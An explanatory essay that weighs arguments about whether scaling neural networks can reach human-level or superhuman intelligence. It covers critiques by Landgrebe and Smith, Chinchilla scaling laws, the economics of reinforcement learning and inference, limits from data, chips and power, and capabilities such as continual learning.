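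The complexity of minds is a good objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle. Chalmers's emulation argument requires only a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a brain's approximate patterns of behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it would be no better at forecasting an open environment. But the original brain has the same limitation and is intelligent anyway, so a simulation that forecast no better than a person would still match human intelligence.

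They also write that minds could be simulable in principle, and that their claim is that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice. That is a claim about feasibility, but their book says that AGI is impossible for "a priori reasons of mathematics". Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that they have not shown this. They cite the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but Turing proved his result by deriving a contradiction, and they offer no such proof. Rapaport thinks they show at most that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems.

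In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith responds that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that people living before calculus could not have imagined it either. Saba finds much of the book convincing but makes the similar point that "never" is a very long time.

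### Does a machine have to model a person?

Rapaport mainly objects to the premise that the only way to build human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. He distinguishes producing the same results as a person from producing them by the same procedure, and says most AI researchers want only the results. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

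*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) distinguishes copying a particular brain from building another system of the same type. Forecasters can simulate a realistic hurricane even though they cannot predict days ahead exactly which houses a real one will hit. Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without reproducing any particular person's choices. Simon adds that even if there are limits on how well any computer can cope with the world, machines may still cope better than people, just as people do better than chimpanzees at many tasks.

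Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI includes any AI that copes with the problems in people's surroundings about as well as people do, whether or not it resembles a brain. They deny that they are demanding a perfect copy. They think engineers need a mathematical model to design any intelligent device, even one only as intelligent as a parrot, and that no such model is available.

Saba replies that people can build systems they cannot model, such as programs that rewrite themselves while running. Deep learning is an everyday example, since developers choose the training procedure and the data without needing a theory of what the finished network will do. Astral Codex Ten also notes that people often build things they don't understand, and suggests that the complexity argument may instead show that nobody can formally guarantee an AI's safety.

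Landgrebe and Smith also argue that any program running on a computer is a process in a logic system, so it can only model a logic system. Simon answers that this confuses the machine that runs a model with the thing being modelled. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, the patterns can be so complex that the only way to find out what happens is to run it. He also points out that neural networks have several features of complex systems during training.

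The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland accepts the impossibility argument but not the claim in the book's title. He thinks machines without general intelligence could still do serious harm through their effects on people (Fjelland 2024, *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*).

### People live in the same changing world

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine would have to cope with an environment full of complex systems. Rapaport and Simon both reply that people have to do this too. Simon adds that if coping means controlling complex systems as well as someone with accurate models could, then people don't cope. They don't know whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack an umbrella and some suntan lotion and "muddle through". If muddling through counts as coping, a machine can presumably do it without accurate models too.

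In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But people have a great deal of preparation, from evolution and years of experience. They also make mistakes when the situation changes, as British drivers do when they first drive in France.

Rapaport asks whether the authors are crediting people with some mysterious, vital power that machines cannot have. They would say no, since they think the mind is physical. But then some physical mechanism lets the brain handle new situations without a complete model of the world, and they don't explain why a trained network could not have one that does the same.

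### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem with training data, because the system's own actions produce the data. AlphaZero did not need a sample of human games, and a robot that keeps learning at work trains on the situations it meets there. Such a system therefore doesn't need a representative sample of human behaviour, which nobody can collect. The main reviewers do not discuss this reply, and research on Peters's gamble shows that it is incomplete.

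Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that chooses what fraction α of its wealth to stake on each toss. It gains 50% of the stake or loses 40%. Starting from 100, its expected wealth after T rounds is

$$100\,(1 + 0.05\alpha)^T$$

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise expected reward, and by that standard the agent should stake everything every time. Almost every agent that does so loses nearly all its wealth. Baumann and colleagues report that a widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimization, learned to lose less but still ended with less wealth than it started with.

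They give a more practical example. A delivery robot can take a short route that earns 90 points per delivery, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, or a safe route that earns 80. The short route has the higher average for a single trip, about 89 points. But a robot that always takes it makes an average of 99 successful deliveries before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points after that.

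The problem in both examples is the goal, which designers can change. In the gamble, an agent that maximised the long-run growth rate of its wealth would stake a quarter of that wealth each round, and its wealth would typically grow by about 0.6% a round. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) describes a way to transform rewards so that standard algorithms can handle such cases. It also cites a proof by Sultan Majeed and Marcus Hutter that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, can converge on non-ergodic processes.

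A changing world is harder to deal with than a badly chosen goal. Baumann and colleagues note that an agent's surroundings may appear to change because they are too complex for it to model, or because other agents are learning too. If developers train an agent in a simulator and then freeze its weights, it will have the same difficulty as a frozen language model whenever the real world differs from the simulator. An agent that keeps learning can adapt if it learns quickly enough and survives its mistakes.

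### Are partial models good enough?

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, write that a machine can at best be a partial emulation of the mind, as a weather forecast is of the weather. This comparison helps their critics, because a partial model of a complex system can be more useful than unaided human judgement. Simon observes in his review that computer models of hurricanes are imperfect but are arguably the best tools people have for coping with them.

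Rapaport argues that all models must be partial, because a mind that attended to everything could never act. A balloonist, for example, doesn't need to know the position of every atom of gas in the balloon. Landgrebe and Smith say that inexact predictions are not good enough for an AI that replaces people in complex tasks. Rapaport asks whether people make exact predictions in such tasks. He suggests that a self-driving car would need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but would not need a mathematical proof that it will never have one.

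The book also warns that any approximation of a complex system will drift exponentially far from reality. This is a serious problem for long forecasts that are never corrected. An error that doubles every day grows about a thousandfold in ten days. But a forecaster who takes new measurements each morning starts again with a small error, and a machine that keeps observing the world can do the same. Long-range planning will remain difficult for both people and machines.

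Landgrebe and Smith attribute high benchmark scores largely to leaked test questions and to developers who tune their systems for the tests. They predict that machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training data. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are evidence against this, because AI models found them first, so no training data could have contained them. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, and that machines are good at logic systems. But then their argument covers only work in which the rules themselves keep changing, such as politics or running a business, rather than intellectual work in general. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes that kind of work, and a machine that was slow to learn from new experience could still be worse at it than people.

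## How scaling works and what limits it

Developers use measurements to predict how capable a neural network will become if they keep making it bigger, because they can't derive this from logic or complexity theory. They train many small models, plot the errors, fit a curve and extend it to the size they want to build. The fitted formula is called a scaling law, and it is the best evidence available about the effect of using more computing.

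### The Chinchilla formula

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss follows a **power law**, which means multiplying the model's size by a given factor always cuts the loss by about the same proportion. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, but both learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

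Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice by training more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining, averaged over all tokens.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
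- E, about 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a finite network. A is 406.4 and α is 0.339.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a finite amount of text. B is 410.7 and β is 0.285.

Training takes roughly 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the size of the network has to halve the text. To see which choice is better, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it more than four times the text. Putting both models into the formula gives:

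| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Total predicted loss, including E | 1.97 | 1.92 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, over seven points higher than Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter.

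They also explained why the OpenAI team had underestimated the importance of training on more text. Developers normally shrink the training steps as a run goes on, and a model reaches its best loss only if the steps are small by the end. The OpenAI team used the same schedule for every run, so models that saw less text stopped while the steps were still large.

### What ten times the compute buys

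The part of the loss above E is the **reducible** loss. If a developer splits a compute budget C between size and text in the best way, N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D to C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula shows that both of the extra terms shrink at the same rate:

$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx C^{-0.155}$$

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, a cut of about 30%. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.23. It would fall to about 0.16 with ten times the compute and to about 0.11 with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase removes the same proportion of the reducible loss, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and yields a smaller absolute gain. Halving the reducible loss takes nearly 90 times the compute.

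Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, not a sign that it has broken down. The curve's only limit on improvement is E, which is a limit on predicting text. E is not a human level of performance, since people are far from perfect at guessing the next word.

### Later estimates

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the DeepMind team's data points from the colours in a published chart, because they could not get the original data. They found that the team's fitting program had stopped too early. The team had also reported error margins so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the team probably had fewer than 500. The corrected exponents, 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for the amount of training text, imply slightly larger gains from scaling. With these exponents, ten times the compute removes about 34% of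 the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute.

The advice to use 20 tokens per parameter still holds, and it fits the corrected formula much better than the original formula, which implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined inconsistencies of up to 15.2% in the stated sizes of the original models and found that the advice held despite them.

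The Chinchilla formula adds the loss from limited model size to the loss from limited training text, as if neither affected the other. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that increasing size and text together lowers the loss by more than this sum predicts. Its formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E, and is the same as Chinchilla's when k equals 1.

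On Meta's training runs, this cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% for models with more parameters and more training text than any used in the fit. On another group's runs, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The choice of formula matters most when predicting far beyond the runs used to fit it. When Videau and colleagues extended both formulas to the compute of the largest current models, the best ratios of text to parameters differed by a factor of 100.

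Even with an agreed formula, the same data can support very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, looked for curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure picks, and extended them to 300 times the largest run. For a given target loss, the compute needed differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves. Some of this gap arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit. But in artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. The curve is so flat at large scales that a small difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute.

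There is good evidence that loss keeps falling as compute grows. It is much less certain how much compute it would take to reach a particular loss when that requires hundreds of times more compute than the largest measured run.

### Why lower loss does not say which abilities appear

People want models that can write a working program or find a mistake in a contract, but the Chinchilla formula predicts only a model's loss. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that people conflate. One is that error falls as a power of compute, which can be tested. The other is that new abilities emerge as error falls, which they argue can't be tested because nobody says which abilities will appear or when.

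The gap exists partly because many tasks require a series of correct steps. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. So if we measure only completed tasks, gradual improvement at each step looks like a long period of almost no progress followed by rapid progress.

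Better measurements can reveal some of this in advance. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the notes for one of a family of open models, reports that below about 10²¹ FLOP of training, scores on hard tests stay close to chance while the probability the model gives the right answer rises smoothly. A developer who tracks that probability can see progress before the score moves, but only for abilities that somebody has thought to test.

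Average loss can also hide large changes in reasoning ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult piece of reasoning, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1. The model would be much better at reasoning, but its average loss would fall by only 0.004. A model could also lower its average loss by learning more obscure names and dates without reasoning any better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a model's test scores from its past scores and the probabilities of individual tokens, and finds that the average discards useful information.

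We can't tell from the scaling laws for pretraining whether deep learning will reach superintelligence, because they are compatible both with a model that has every human ability and with one that predicts text very well but lacks several of those abilities.

### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

Developers usually measure reinforcement learning on checkable tasks by the percentage of problems a model solves. That percentage cannot exceed 100, so a power law is a poor fit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead. With slightly simplified symbols, it is

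$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

where R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, R_max is the ceiling it approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half the total gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. Take a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and b equal to 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid and 56% at ten times C_mid, and a further tenfold increase adds only about three points.

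Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to find out what affects the ceiling. Some popular techniques only helped models reach the same ceiling sooner, but other changes raised it. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. They also found that a method that looks better in a short run can be worse in a long one. Each ceiling is specific to a method, a model and a set of problems, and larger models had higher ceilings.

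The team then tested the curve on a single run of 100,000 processor-hours. They fitted it to the first half and correctly predicted the second. Such a prediction can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it extrapolates only twofold, far less than people do with pretraining scaling laws.

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after training, with one attempt at each problem and with 1,024. In mathematics, training usually raised the score for one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024. The trained model had settled on approaches that usually work and had nearly stopped trying rarer ones, including some that were the only way to solve a few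 hard problems. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model almost always failed, training only on mathematics raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The effect varied with the task, the model and the training problems, so neither side is right in general.

### Longer reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps helps because a network does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so more tokens mean more arithmetic before the final answer. Developers can also run many attempts in parallel. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is over 99%. This helps only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt, which is one reason progress has been fastest on problems whose answers computers can check.

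In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared the returns from using compute for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning. He used OpenAI's published charts of how its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Letting the model reason for about 100 times longer raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training.

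Ord then compared reinforcement learning and reasoning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Earlier studies suggest that the compute used for reasoning has to grow about 1,000-fold to give the same benefit as a 100-fold increase in training compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as reasoning does, six instead of three, so Ord estimates that matching the gain from one of those steps would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

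Companies could afford that at first because they were using so little compute for reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. When it uses as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in 2025, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that one or two more jumps were likely, and that further gains would no longer be cheap after that.

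Longer reasoning has no such starting cost, but users pay for it every time. On three benchmarks, Ord (2025) attributed 82%, 63% and 92% of the improvement in reasoning models to longer reasoning, and the rest to better answers at the same length. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, to calculate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. On software tasks, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its most economical. Near the longest tasks each model could manage, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $350, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, and Ord suspects they are too high.

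Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning drives much of the gain but disputes both of Ord's pessimistic conclusions. The 10,000-fold figure is based on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and on methods that OpenAI had little reason to make efficient. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast as a standard one. The cost of a given ability also falls quickly, by very roughly five to ten times a year, so work that cost $350 an hour would cost between $35 and $70 a year later. In April 2025 one of OpenAI's models needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and in December a newer one needed 5 million.

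This answer addresses cost well, since the newest abilities are expensive only for a while, but it is weaker on whether reinforcement learning can carry progress much further, because steady gains still require exponentially more compute even on a steeper curve. In a February 2026 forum debate, *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning improves only abilities that companies can score automatically and care enough to train, so benchmarks may overstate progress elsewhere.

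### Small new models that beat large old ones

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, warned in 2022, well before most of these figures existed, that the world might not have enough data or compute for scaling to continue. He added that some important tasks, such as working out what people imply without saying it, might not improve with scale at all. He cited a calculation that scaling up to master BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used that year. In 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he argued that the model fell well short of the leap many had expected and that scaling alone would not lead to AGI.

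The electricity calculation assumes that methods will not change. The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticizes scaling by showing how much they have changed. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better, because some laws regulate models by the compute used to train them. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, recounts some of her evidence, including that Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B and that Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker also finds smaller models outperforming larger ones across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

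Part of the explanation is that the two models differ less in training compute than in size. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but by the 6ND rule it took only about five times as much compute to train. Hooker's point is still strong, because the Chinchilla formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon. Something the formula leaves out, such as cleaner text or better training methods, must have outweighed that predicted advantage.

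This evidence shows that compute is not the only thing that matters, but not that it has stopped mattering, because whoever trains the next large model can use the same improvements. Researchers often treat better methods as a multiplier on compute. If a new method reaches the old loss with a third of the compute, using it with five times the compute is like having fifteen times as much under the old method. With the 2022 exponents, five times the compute removes 22% of the reducible loss, and fifteen times removes 34%.

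Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months and could then match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta measured the saving by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models, and is now training larger ones with the same methods. Some improvements help more at larger scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from OpenAI's 2020 advice to the Chinchilla rule was equivalent to having 1.75 times as much compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times as much for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM.

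The evidence favors the idea that better methods multiply the effect of scale over the idea that they are replacing it. Hooker's argument still counts against scaling in the strict sense, since a developer who only added compute would soon fall behind. It counts much less against the incremental approach, which allows for better methods. Nobody has a law that predicts how quickly people will find those methods, so the pace remains uncertain.

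### Text

Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the compute used for Grok 4, would need a model with about 41 trillion parameters and roughly 800 trillion tokens of text, over fifty times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast posted on the forum LessWrong, predicts that pretraining will use up the available natural text this decade.

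Developers can train on the same text several times, though each extra pass teaches the model less. They can also use **synthetic data**, which is text written by a model. A model that learns from its own unfiltered output gains no new facts about the world and may reinforce its mistakes. Synthetic data is more useful when it contains added information, for example because a stronger model wrote it or a program discarded the wrong answers.

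Reinforcement learning further reduces the need for human-written text, since the model writes its own attempts and learns from the checker's results. Khatri and colleagues used their 100,000 processor-hours to train on only about 53,000 mathematics problems. But a long attempt may yield just one piece of information, whether the answer was right. Ord estimates that the method yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. Reinforcement learning therefore replaces part of the shortage of text with a need for more compute.

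Companies are also paying people to make new data. Ilya Sutskever called data "the fossil fuel of AI" in 2024, but SemiAnalysis' *The future of Meta superintelligence* argues that the comparison wrongly treats the supply as fixed. Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which supply expert-written examples and practice tasks, each take in more than $1 billion a year. Such data works well for teaching skills that an expert can demonstrate or a program can score. But this approach can't produce hundreds of trillions of tokens, so it changes the kind of data models learn from more than it increases the amount.

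### Chips

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The growth comes from using more chips at once, better chips, and longer training runs. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs keep growing faster than chip sales, each will need a larger share of the world's chips than the last, which can't continue indefinitely.

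Training runs are also close to their maximum practical length. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and finds economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. The largest runs should reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth would fall by a third on a logarithmic scale, turning a fivefold annual increase into a roughly threefold one. Companies could compensate by buying more chips, but the bottlenecks are often in specialised parts of the industry. Epoch AI found that in 2025 they were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

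Chips may also stop improving. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued this in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argues that computation is physical, and that moving numbers between memory and processor now limits chips more than arithmetic does. In his view, most recent gains came from improvements that engineers can make only once, such as storing each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 can roughly double a chip's speed each time, but there are few bits left to remove.

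Dan Fu of Together AI replied that developers waste much of what their chips can already do. In the company's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that designing software and hardware together would yield another tenfold gain. The two appeared together on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Their claims are compatible, because the gains from using existing chips better eventually run out. John Hennessy, a pioneer of processor design, supports part of Dettmers's case in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), which shows that the time between generations of chip technology is lengthening.

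According to Epoch AI, training compute grows fivefold a year while the cost of training grows 3.5-fold, so cheaper computing contributes a factor of about 1.4 a year. If hardware stopped improving, the same growth in spending would still buy 3.5 times as much compute each year. The difference would be small for a year or two, but after ten years compute would be about 36 times lower than if hardware had kept improving. Dettmers's argument therefore gives reason to expect scaling to become more expensive, but it doesn't show that scaling must stop. Today's chips are also still far from the physical limits on computing.

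### Electricity and money

The largest AI data centres now approach one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single data centre's power use has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Chips do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, far too little to offset the growth in demand. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. At the current pace, one gigawatt would become sixteen in forty months, so reaching the top of that range would not require faster growth.

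Data centres of that size can take years to build. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as typical for very large sites, and four to five for Meta's Hyperion. A company that must commit years before it can train a model takes a bigger risk that the model won't be worth it.

Funding is harder to forecast than electricity because it depends on what investors believe. A training run that cost $500 million in 2026 would cost $75 billion in 2030 if costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, also uses Epoch AI's data but finds that the cost of the most expensive runs has grown more slowly. The most expensive run known by July 2026 cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, so the record roughly doubled each year. Companies now disclose little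 about their training runs, so the true maximum may be higher. Dubach counts $500 billion in new spending commitments by the largest cloud companies and more than $1 trillion for the industry overall. Companies can spend this much only if AI sales keep growing or investors expect them to.

### To 2030 and after

Epoch AI combined these limits in a forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which concludes that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Besides power, chips and data, it considers a "latency wall", the minimum time each training step takes however many chips a company owns. This minimum exists because signals have to pass through a network's layers in order and the chips have to exchange results at every step.

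With the 2022 exponents, a run 400 times larger than Grok 4's would remove about 60% of the remaining reducible loss, or 66% with the re-estimated exponents. Both figures assume that there is enough fresh text and that the starting point is a pretraining run at Grok 4's full scale, which probably makes them too high. But they also assume that methods don't improve, which biases them low.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise finds that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely reasons for a slowdown. But this growth is not certain to happen just because it is feasible. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, from a year earlier. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP should have followed by then. Either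 a company has done one without announcing it, or companies have moved spending from single large runs to reinforcement learning, experiments and serving users.

Growth at this pace requires spending to multiply every year, which can't last long in an industry that already takes a noticeable share of the economy. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly, starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. Progress that took about six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. The forecast concerns compute and text, so a tenfold gain from better methods, like the one Meta reports from nine months' work, would shorten that time considerably.

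## Abilities that critics say larger networks will still lack

More compute lowers a model's loss, but nobody can tell from the loss which abilities the model will have. Several prominent researchers think networks will lack some human abilities no matter how large they get, and a few have left the big AI companies to build something else. They most often mention learning from a few examples, learning after training has ended, modelling how the world works, and forming new concepts.

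### Learning from a few examples

A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a driving licence, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as much, plus billions more in simulation. Yet one might still drive in circles for no clear reason, according to Transformer. The usual explanation for this difference is that a network starts with random weights and changes them in small steps, so it needs many examples of everything, while a person can connect a new task to things they already know.

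The comparison is a bit unfair to the cars. By sixteen, the teenager has spent about 93,000 waking hours learning to see, judge distances and guess what other people will do. At 30 miles an hour, the cars' 200 million miles would take about 6.7 million hours. If we count the teenager's whole waking life as practice, the cars have had about 70 times as much practice on real roads, though the simulated miles would raise that figure. The cars may also have needed far fewer than 200 million miles to become competent.

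Evolution gave the teenager a further head start. Newborn babies prefer looking at blobs arranged like a face. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Convergent Research, suggests that people may not be better learners in general, only better at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world". Instincts about faces and social life don't help anyone predict how a protein folds, so people may have no such advantage there.

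Yann LeCun makes almost the opposite argument. At a conference in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). According to the article's headline, a four-year-old has *seen more* of the world than ChatGPT. If so, children learn from a different kind of data rather than less of it, and training on more video might close much of the gap. If children do need less data, the remedy is a better learning algorithm. Critics often use both arguments together, although the two point to different solutions.

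Language models can also learn some things quickly. If a prompt contains three sentences that use an invented word, a good model will usually use the word correctly in a fourth, with no change to its weights. This works best when the new task resembles something in the training data. Neither models nor people can learn to drive a car just by reading about it.

How much slow learning matters depends on the field. A system can easily practise chess or programming millions of times, and developers can give what one copy learns to every other copy. But it could practise handling a new kind of financial crisis that many times only in a simulation, which might be wrong.

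### Learning after training

A language model with frozen weights can use the text in its context window (the text it can take in at once), but it keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends. LeCun considers this lack of lasting memory one of the main limits of LLMs, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

One obstacle to leaving the training program running after a model is deployed is that the same weights support many skills, so a change that improves one can damage another. Researchers call this **catastrophic forgetting**. Pretraining mostly avoids it by mixing all kinds of text together, so the network keeps practising old skills while it learns new ones. A model working in an accounts department would see little except accounts, so it would lose most of that practice. The size of the training steps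 is also a problem, because small steps teach the model very little from a single experience and large ones make forgetting worse.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that AI companies spend money training models in advance on particular office skills, such as making a consultant's PowerPoint slides. He infers that the companies expect their models to keep doing badly at learning on the job. That is reasonable, but teaching a common skill once and giving it to every user could be worthwhile even if models learned well on the job.

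Developers work around frozen weights by letting a model save notes and search them later. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's name or the cause of last week's bug, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Rereading notes also doesn't improve a model the way practice improves an apprentice. Developers can train the next model on data collected during use, but that takes months.

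According to *Roadmap to AGI*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the world is too complex to fit into one round of pretraining, so an intelligent system has to learn "at runtime", while it is being used. Supporters of scaling often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat methods built on human knowledge. The two views are consistent, since a system that keeps learning from its own experience can also use a lot of computation, and it depends less on human knowledge than a system trained on human text.

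Dario Amodei thinks the problem is easier. *Roadmap to AGI* quotes his forecast that "continual learning will be satisfactorily addressed in 2026". In mid-2026, Transformer still described the weights of LLMs as frozen. The word "satisfactorily" is also vague, because Amodei could count longer context windows and better notes as a solution, while Sutton presumably would not.

### Silver's bet on experience alone

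David Silver, who studied under Sutton, led reinforcement learning at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. He wants systems to get their intelligence from experience and play, without imitating any human data. Reinforcement learning mostly improves how today's language models use what they have already learned from text.

An important method of this type is **temporal difference learning**, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. The system keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from each situation s. When it acts, receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′, it corrects the earlier estimate:

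$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

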